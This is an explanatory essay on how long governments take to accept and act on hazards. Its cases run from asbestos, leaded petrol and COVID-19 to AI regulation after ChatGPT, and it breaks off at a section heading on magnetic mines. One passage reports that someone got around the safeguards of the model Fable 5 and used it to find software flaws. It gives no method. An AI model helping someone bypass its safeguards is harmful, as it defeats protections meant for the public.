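For the 2001 volume, the agency chose 14 well-known hazards to workers, the public or the environment that were by then understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. It asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did and when, and what harm or expense resulted from their action or inaction. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20 cases, including leaded petrol, tobacco and some newer technologies whose risks were still disputed.

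In every case in the first volume, people wrongly thought something was harmless. The collection therefore can't show how long acceptance usually takes, since it excludes warnings that officials heeded at once. Many authors had also taken part in the events they described. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had done the first study to follow a group of exposed workers over time. This involvement gave the authors detailed knowledge, but it also meant they had a side in the argument.

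The table gives six cases from the two volumes. The last date for each case is when a measure first ended or sharply cut the exposure in the country named.

| Hazard | First credible warning | First effective action | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, a solvent that damages bone marrow | 1897 | 1987: US limit for workplace air cut to one part per million | 90 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1999: British ban on the last type in use | 101 |
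| Lead in petrol | 1922 | 1986: US limit cut by over 90% from the levels of the early 1970s | 64 |
| DES, a synthetic hormone given in pregnancy | 1938 | 1971: US regulator tells doctors to stop | 33 |
| Mercury in Minamata Bay, Japan | 1956 | 1968: factory ends the process that released it | 12 |
| TBT, a ship paint that harms shellfish | about 1976 | 1982: French ban on its use on small boats | 6 |

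These totals include the later stages as well as the acceptance lag, but the two are easy to tell apart in Minamata. Doctors reported the first patients in May 1956, and by late 1959 scientists advising the health ministry had identified the poison as an organic mercury compound in the local seafood. The government did not officially blame the Chisso chemical factory until September 1968, four months after the factory stopped using the process that produced the poison. Meanwhile, a similar factory had poisoned people in Niigata.

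France acted quickly on TBT partly because paint containing it was ruining the oyster farms of Arcachon Bay, a local industry that could count the money it was losing.

Governments that had the same science also acted at different speeds. The United States banned DES as a growth promoter for cattle in the 1970s, but Europe did not do so until 1987. The United States also banned aerosol sprays containing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1977, several years before most of Europe.

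### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. In 1906 the physician Montague Murray told an official committee about a patient who had died of scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten who had worked in the same room. But Murray added that factories were now more careful about dust, and the committee left asbestos off the list of causes for which workers could claim compensation.

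The factory inspectorate looked at asbestos again in 1911 and 1917 and found too little evidence to do more. Insurers acted without proof of the cause, because waiting for it would have lost them money. By 1918 American and Canadian companies generally refused to sell life insurance to asbestos workers, according to Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential.

In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke described the lungs of Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos textile worker from Rochdale who had died at 33. The government then commissioned a study of 363 asbestos workers, which found in 1930 that about a quarter had scarred lungs. Parliament's rules on factory dust followed in 1931. The first evidence of the disease, now called asbestosis, dates from the late 1890s, so the danger took about 32 years to be accepted.

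The rules covered only the dustiest jobs in asbestos factories, not the builders, shipyard workers and pipe insulators who handled the finished product, and they took no account of cancer. The danger had to be proved again for each new disease and each new group of victims. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked for at least 20 years at a Rochdale factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The effect was so large that he needed to study only 113 men. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had merely lived near the mines.

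Britain introduced broader asbestos rules in 1969, but its imports kept rising until the early 1970s. A ban on the blue and brown types took effect in 1986. The government decided in 1998 to ban white asbestos too, and that ban took effect in 1999. Around that time, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. The European Environment Agency cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years, all from past exposure.

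### Leaded petrol

Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale, so there was no detection lag. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned his superiors that lead from exhausts might become a serious menace to public health. Drivers in Dayton, Ohio, bought the first leaded petrol in February 1923.

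In October 1924 five men died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive for petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A committee of experts then studied the question for about seven months, comparing men who worked with leaded petrol to men who did not. It saw no sign of disease from normal use and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and asked for the research to continue. Sales resumed that year.

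Industry paid for most of the research that followed. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory was funded by the makers of the lead additive and their partners, dominated the subject for about 40 years. He held that the body naturally contains some lead and can cope with it below a certain level, and that critics had to prove actual harm before anyone restricted the product. By then, nearly everyone in rich countries had absorbed lead from traffic, so researchers could find few unexposed people to use for comparison.

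The geochemist Clair Patterson came to the subject through his work on the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that the lead in American bodies was about 100 times the natural amount, and that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first reductions of lead in gasoline in 1973, about 51 years after Clark's warning.

Agreement that lead harmed health was only part of the reason for reducing its use in petrol. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which they were about to fit to new cars to meet limits on other pollutants. The reductions then produced some of the best evidence that they had been needed. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in the lead sold in petrol. Officials could not have obtained this evidence without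 first reducing the lead in petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### How often early warnings were wrong

One objection to histories of ignored warnings is that many alarms are false, and a government that acted on all of them would waste a great deal of money. The 2001 volume's editors looked for cases of needless precaution to include. They asked industry representatives for examples, and some pointed to a book with about 25, but after a closer look would not put forward even the strongest half dozen. The volume appeared with no false alarms in it.

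Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the 2013 volume. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against the suspected risk and later science showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases passed: the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, and the response to a blight of maize. Their costs were mainly economic, though the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms on which no regulator had acted.

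The four false alarms make up under 5% of the 88 cases, but this is not the rate at which warnings are wrong. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did great harm, and it isn't counted here because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Counting only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks gives a fairer rate of about one in eight. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the false alarms would slightly outnumber the real risks.

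The labels are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States, although most American forests showed no harm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study called many highly uncertain risks "real". The list also comes largely from critics of regulation, so it leaves out warnings that everyone now accepts, such as those about asbestos. Still, the study establishes that well-documented cases of regulators acting against a nonexistent danger are hard to find, even for people looking for them.

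### Whether COVID-19 spreads through the air

Money explains much less of the dispute over how COVID-19 spreads. On 28 March 2020 WHO wrote on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It held that the virus travelled mainly on surfaces and in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so people should keep their distance and wash their hands. If the virus also floated in fine particles, called aerosols, it could build up in a closed room and infect someone on the far side. Ventilation, filters and better masks would then matter much more.

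Infection specialists had taught the droplet theory for most of a century. They commonly held that only particles smaller than five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) stay in the air, but physicists who study aerosols knew that much larger ones can too. Historians traced the mistake to tuberculosis research, in which particles had to be smaller than roughly five micrometres to reach deep into the lungs. Later writers had apparently confused this limit with the size below which particles stay in the air.

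On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Washington state met to rehearse, and 53 of them became confirmed or probable cases of COVID-19. In early April, 36 scientists led by the physicist Lidia Morawska urged WHO to take airborne spread seriously. WHO's advisers wanted stronger evidence, and many hospitals were short of the masks that an airborne disease would require. On 6 July, Morawska and Donald Milton, a specialist in airborne infection, published an open letter supported by 239 scientists.

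WHO's position then changed in steps. On 9 July 2020 it accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. On 30 April 2021 it stated that the virus can spread in such rooms because aerosols stay in the air or travel further than a metre. It began using the word "airborne" for ordinary transmission on 23 December 2021. Measured from the scientists' appeal in April 2020, the acceptance lag was nearly 13 months if it ends with the April 2021 statement, and more than 20 months if it ends when WHO began using the word "airborne".

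This was quick compared with asbestos, but the virus spread around the world in far less time. WHO was also recommending better ventilation well before it changed its wording in April 2021. In 2022 its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

### New kinds of computer attack

Computer security experts expect new threats and have no century-old theory to protect. In *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, Elovici and Rokach (2014) measured how fast these experts react. For each of five kinds of attack, they looked up the year of the first report, the first scientific paper and the first patent application. They used the patent application as a sign that companies had begun to develop products.

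| Kind of attack | First report | First scientific paper | First patent application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (fraudulent messages that steal passwords) | 1987 | 1988 | 2004 |
| SQL injection (database commands typed into a web form) | 1998 | 1998 | 2004 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 |
| Distributed denial of service (many computers flooding one target) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
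| Advanced persistent threats (long, well-funded intrusions) | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 |

Researchers usually took about a year to react. Elovici and Rokach say industry took one to six years, but their own dates give two to six years for four of the attacks and 17 years for phishing. Elsewhere in the paper they date phishing to 1996, which would shorten that gap to eight years. They suggest that companies wait to react until they see a market.

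The study counts from the first report under a recognisable name, so it misses any time an attack spent unnamed. Patents are a rough guide, since a company can sell a defence without patenting it. Acceptance did not bring protection. SQL injection was still among the most common attacks on websites when the study came out, although programmers can prevent it by designing a website properly and researchers wrote about it in the year of the first report.

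### Recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes accepted that a danger was real before it harmed anyone. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

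In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. The first was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted that the danger was only potential. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause.

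About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, the safeguards included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. ORF Middle East, a think tank, credits the meeting with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

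The dangerous organisms that scientists feared would come from recombinant DNA research never appeared, and the US National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules in 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated. The Asilomar conference is evidence that scientists can agree quickly to treat a possible danger as serious, but not that they are good at telling which dangers are real.

### Mirror bacteria

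The molecules of life have a handedness. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. No one has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate that one could be created in 10 to 30 years.

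Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), most antibiotics would not work against it, and protecting every threatened species would probably be impossible. If so, the only effective countermeasure would be prevention before the emergence date.

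Biologists had discussed the idea informally for decades. Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that in 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity work that included mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* with a long technical report. The scientists, several of whom had earlier hoped to make mirror organisms themselves, argued that no one should create them unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary.

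Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to a Think Global Health article by some of the people behind the campaign. They knew of no one still trying to make mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the warning that year and supported its main findings.

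Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, disagreed with the warning about mirror bacteria. He told Scientific American that they would compete badly with natural bacteria and would not survive well, and he doubted the value of raising an alarm so early (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

The firmest decision so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which was issued on 20 July and bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It came 19 months after the warning in *Science*, a slightly faster response than the guidelines of 1976. The funding ban takes up one footnote, and the policy leaves privately funded research to later action. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

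Britain has promised to work on the risks, and one American and one Chinese arms control organisation have jointly called for national and international frameworks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). But Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy, notes that no government had passed a law against such research by September 2026.

### Few actors, little money and a cheap pause

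Few laboratories could work on recombinant DNA in 1974 or mirror bacteria in 2024. In both cases, hardly anyone was earning money from the work yet, and stopping meant giving up little. These conditions could explain why scientists accepted the danger so quickly, but two successes aren't enough to tell which of them mattered.

People can be slow to accept a danger even when few actors are involved. One company sold the lead additive in America in 1925, and one factory poisoned Minamata Bay. Both businesses had a valuable product to defend. Acceptance can also be slow without a commercial motive. WHO sold nothing and still took more than a year to change its account of how COVID-19 spreads.

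Research on dangerous viruses is a harder test, because it met most of the same conditions. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days but resumed after a year, without settling whether the work was worth the risk. The American government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017. The July 2026 policy bans federal money for a wide range of such experiments, and the American Society for Microbiology objects that this will weaken defences against disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

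Virologists believed that their experiments would help them prepare for pandemics, so they stood to lose a lot from a permanent halt. WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond scientific curiosity, because chemists can probably make useful mirror molecules without them. The benefits lost by stopping the work therefore explain the difference between the two cases better than the number of laboratories or the money already invested.

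In mirror biology, too, most scientists in the debate would give up creating a mirror organism, but they disagree about the steps that lead to it. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body, so they might make long-lasting drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could produce these molecules in quantity, but it would also bring a living mirror cell much closer. Some scientists want to forbid making a mirror ribosome, according to WHO, but others have yet to agree on where research should stop.

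## From an accepted danger to a government decision

Officials who accept that a danger is real still need legal authority to make anyone change what they do. If an existing law gives them that authority, they can act within hours. Otherwise a legislature has to pass a new law, and an agency often has to write detailed rules under it.

### How long ordinary rules take

In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a bill in the same wording and the president must sign it. Congress usually writes laws in general terms and leaves the details to agencies. An agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, responds to them and publishes a final version. Companies and people affected by the rule can then challenge it in court.

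The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, issued 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that each standard took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public notice that OSHA was working on it to the final text. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Sixteen took ten years or more.

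OSHA took an average of about 54 months to publish a draft, more than half of the average total time. Courts have held that OSHA must show that each affected industry has the technology to comply with a standard and can afford to do so. OSHA staff visit workplaces to find out, but they can usually enter only if the employer agrees. Designing a survey of an industry and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. Consulting small businesses adds several months. OSHA's priorities also change, and work on one standard can draw staff away from several others.

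The nine standards for which Congress or the courts set timetables took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress exempted OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine.

GAO's average includes, as finished, two standards that were later overturned. The fastest standard, finished in January 1989, set new exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limits substance by substance. The other standard, on repetitive strain and similar injuries, took more than eight years, and Congress cancelled it within months.

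The average also leaves out unfinished cases. OSHA began work on a standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, in 1997 and had not issued one when GAO published its study. The final rule came in March 2016, after about 19 years. GAO's figure of 4.2 years for benzene starts in 1983 and leaves out an earlier attempt that the courts had rejected.

People can die while an agency works on a rule. In 2006, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA write a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Sugar dust exploded at a Georgia refinery in 2008 and killed 14 workers, and iron dust explosions killed five more in 2011. OSHA still had no rule nearly six years after the recommendation, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy.

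OSHA is unusually slow. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules from several agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The sample was too small to represent the whole government, and most of the agencies kept little data on how long their rules took. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years on average. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years for such rules.

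These figures start when the agency begins work or first lists the rule on its public agenda, so they exclude any earlier wait. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, began most of its rulemaking within two years of an order from Congress or a safety recommendation, according to GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001).

### Decisions in an emergency

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required the company to test whether the product was safe, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that the medicine contained alcohol.

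President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law on 25 June 1938 that required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Doctors had reported the first deaths about eight and a half months earlier, but the Senate had received the first version of the bill in June 1933. Congress took five years to pass the law, and the poisonings sped up only the last eight months. Supporters would have needed more time after the deaths if they had not already drafted a bill.

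Officials with existing powers can act faster still. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Congress took ten weeks to pass a law that put the federal government in charge of airport screening.

In late September 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol painkiller capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. The FDA issued rules requiring tamper-resistant packaging on 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths. It already had the power to regulate packaging, and drug makers wanted one national rule instead of many local ones.

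Grounding aircraft for a few days or adding a seal to a bottle is also a simpler decision than setting a limit on a chemical that thousands of businesses use. An agency therefore could not save the full difference between 37 days and 93 months just by hurrying.

An emergency power may also be hard to use. OSHA can issue a temporary standard without first asking for comments if workers are in grave danger. But it issued none between 1983 and GAO's study in 2012, because it found the necessary evidence hard to assemble. In June 2021, more than a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, it issued one for health-care workers. That November it ordered large employers to have their staff vaccinated or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the order two months later.

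### Restrictions on COVID-19

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. This was the strongest alarm it could raise under the International Health Regulations, but it did not oblige governments to restrict anything. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, 39 days later. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and issued advice on social distancing on 16 March. Britain announced its lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the WHO declaration.

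In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the handling of the pandemic, called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments had waited to see how the virus would spread when they could have been testing, tracing contacts and preparing hospitals. Some governments acted earlier, including Taiwan's, which began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, a month before WHO's declaration.

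A lack of legal powers does not explain most of the delay. Britain imposed its lockdown under a public health law from 1984, which ministers could have used weeks earlier had they decided to. Parliament also passed a new Coronavirus Act in March 2020, which took only six days from introduction to royal assent.

In May 2020 epidemiologists at Columbia University estimated how many deaths that kind of delay had caused in the United States. They built a model of how the virus spread within and between counties, fitted it to reported cases and deaths, and then reran it with the mid-March fall in transmission starting earlier. About 65,000 Americans had died by 3 May. They estimated that about 36,000 fewer would have died if the same measures had begun one week earlier, and 54,000 fewer if they had begun two weeks earlier.

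These are reductions of 55% and 83%. If an outbreak doubles every six days, acting one week earlier cuts its size by 55% and acting two weeks earlier cuts it by 80%, which is nearly the same result.

The estimate assumes that Americans would have kept apart as strictly on 1 March as they did two weeks later. Many probably would not have, when the country had reported only a few deaths. The estimate also stops at 3 May, so it can't show how many of the deaths would only have come later, once governments lifted the restrictions.

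### AI law after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Governments' response time can be divided into two periods, before and after they first officially recognised the new capability. Most recognised it well before they had binding rules. The table shows some of the main steps.

| Action | Date | Days after ChatGPT's release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data-protection authority restricts ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 120 | EU data-protection law, in force since 2018 |
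| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 132 | Existing laws on cybersecurity and data |
| China's rules take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 | The same laws |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Existing powers, including a 1950 law on defence production |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | A new law, the AI Act |

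Italy was quickest because it needed no new law. Its data-protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and restored the service on 28 April. But the authority can act only on data protection, so its order did not address fraud, cyberattacks or anything else people might do with the model.

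China's regulators could build the August rules on earlier work. They had already written rules on "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates text, images or sound, and these took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release. The final text of the August rules was also milder than the draft, and it exempted research and products that companies did not offer to the Chinese public.

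The American order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. A president can act quickly by relying only on presidential powers, but the next president can cancel the decision just as quickly.

The response time depends on which model the count starts from. The Chinese rules took effect 154 days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a shorter interval than for ChatGPT. But the same rules covered both models, and regulators had begun work before GPT-4 came out, so China did not respond faster to GPT-4. Listing the models as separate cases would wrongly suggest that China was speeding up.

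Some capabilities have no rules of their own yet. Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. Related systems can redesign known toxins so that companies that make DNA to order may not recognise them. At the end of 2025, more than five years later, no binding rules aimed at this kind of AI had taken effect in the United States, Britain, China or the EU. Five years is only a rough figure for this unfinished case, because AlphaFold 2 did not itself create the danger when it appeared.

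### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. In the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission drafts a law, the European Parliament and the member states' governments each decide what they want to change, and then they negotiate a common text.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – |
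| Parliament and governments agree on its contents | 8 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on a few uses begin to apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Most rules for high-risk systems: original date | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
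| The same rules: latest date in the Commission's 2025 proposal | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

The original proposal sorted AI by what people used it for. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as choosing between job applicants. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme. People can use the same model for almost anything, so negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

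The EU had a draft law on AI before the technology that worried people most reached the public. This probably saved time, since the negotiators could add to an existing text. But the rules for that technology began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not fine a company for breaking them until a year after that.

The high-risk rules depended on technical standards for how companies should comply, and the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, the deadline would be August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the law.

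### American action in 2026

The American government moved much faster in 2026, without a new statute. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, according to Newsday. He signed an order in June without a ceremony. It called for a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models with the government for review. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that a compulsory system would have needed an existing statute or a new law.

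That same month the government used an existing statute. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no other way to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

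The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. This avoided Congress and ordinary rulemaking, but export law did not fit the problem well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the "release" of a technology to a foreigner. A person who uses an AI model over the internet sees only its answers, not the model, so it is doubtful whether any release takes place. The letter also cited a rule about foreign military intelligence without explaining how the models would serve it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

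The letter did not explain the government's security concern either. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. It objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing two models did little to reduce the harm attackers could do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold of danger.

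The voluntary framework has been no more open. The White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to read the framework while working on its own AI law. The administration later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the system as voluntary in name only and licensing in practice (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

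On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It contained four commitments but no deadlines, which the government and the companies agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. The companies promised only to "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

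The accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a standard. But the accord does not end the decision lag, because it is not a binding decision like an OSHA standard, which a company can be fined for breaking.

Existing powers explain much of the speed of the response in Italy in 2023 and in Washington in June 2026. They aren't sufficient, because someone must still decide to use them, as Britain's use of its 1984 law in the pandemic shows. They also tend to fit a new danger badly, because legislators wrote them for something else. Secrecy is a separate problem that governments can often avoid. The Italian authority published its order and its reasons, so OpenAI could see what it had to change.

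### The case for legal restraint

In all of these comparisons, a quicker decision counts as a better one. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies rarely need new laws. In his account, people first marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church, for example, first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it. Novels, comic books, radio and video games caused similar alarm.

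Dickinson gives several reasons to expect early laws to be bad. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so they write rules before it is clear which questions the rules need to answer. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and the most money to spend on it, and the resulting rules burden their smaller rivals. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, for instance, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Rules are also hard to change, because the procedures for amending them are slow.

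He would rely mainly on laws that already apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for injury. Judges can extend these to new cases one at a time. He thinks new legislation should be "rare, modest, and general".

The AI Act supports part of his argument. Lawmakers designed it around uses of AI and had to add a chapter when general-purpose models became popular. OSHA's early history supports it too. In 1970 Congress gave the Labor Department two years to adopt existing industry safety standards without asking for public comment. The department quickly adopted hundreds of requirements, but four decades later the great majority had never changed, according to GAO, despite large advances in machinery and equipment.

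But Dickinson takes his history mainly from printing, broadcasting, video games and the internet, where people mostly feared the spread of bad ideas and morals. A history of asbestos and leaded petrol would give a different impression. British and American courts could award compensation for injuries throughout the decades when asbestos use grew, but this did not prevent the deaths it caused. A worker cannot sue until he is ill and can show the cause, which for asbestos may take 30 years. Compensation also cannot repair a harm too large for the company responsible to pay for.

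Mandatory reviews partly address Dickinson's objection that rules become outdated. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for certain pollutants regularly, and agency officials told GAO that this requirement had helped them set standards. The law that created OSHA has no such requirement.

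## Building defences against new weapons

The best-dated records of how long it takes to build a countermeasure come from wars, because armies notice new weapons quickly and count the losses. Four dates matter for each weapon in this section: when defenders could first have known about it, when the enemy first used it, when a working defence existed, and when that defence changed the outcome.

### Poison gas

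Governments had thought about gas long before anyone used it on a large scale. An international declaration of 1899 renounced shells made to spread poisonous gas, and the British War Office began testing tear gas shells in 1913, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas*. But when the German army released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, none of the French, British and Canadian troops in its path had protective equipment, according to the Canadian War Museum's *Small-Box Respirator* (2014). The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and about 50 guns.

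The Germans used gas again on 24 April, two days after the first attack. Canadian officers told their men to breathe through cloths soaked in water or urine, which kept some of the chlorine out of their lungs. On 3 May, 11 days after the first attack, the British Army handed out 30,000 cotton pads soaked in sodium bicarbonate, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*. The second attack gained only a little ground, and four more in May failed to break the Allied hold on Ypres. The cloths and pads helped, but the Germans had also lost the advantage of surprise.

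Better masks followed quickly. The Hypo helmet of mid-1915 was a chemically treated hood devised by Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland. In late 1915 the Germans introduced phosgene, a colourless gas deadlier than chlorine, and the British changed the chemicals in the hood. In April 1916 the British introduced the small box respirator, in which a hose joined the mask to a canister of filtering material. Edward Harrison, the chemist who developed it, died of pneumonia in November 1918 after repeatedly exposing himself to gas in experiments.

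The British therefore had a crude defence in 11 days and a good one in about a year. But in July 1917, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Small box respirator*, the Germans began using mustard gas, which also burns the skin. A mask alone could no longer fully protect soldiers from gas.

### The magnetic mine

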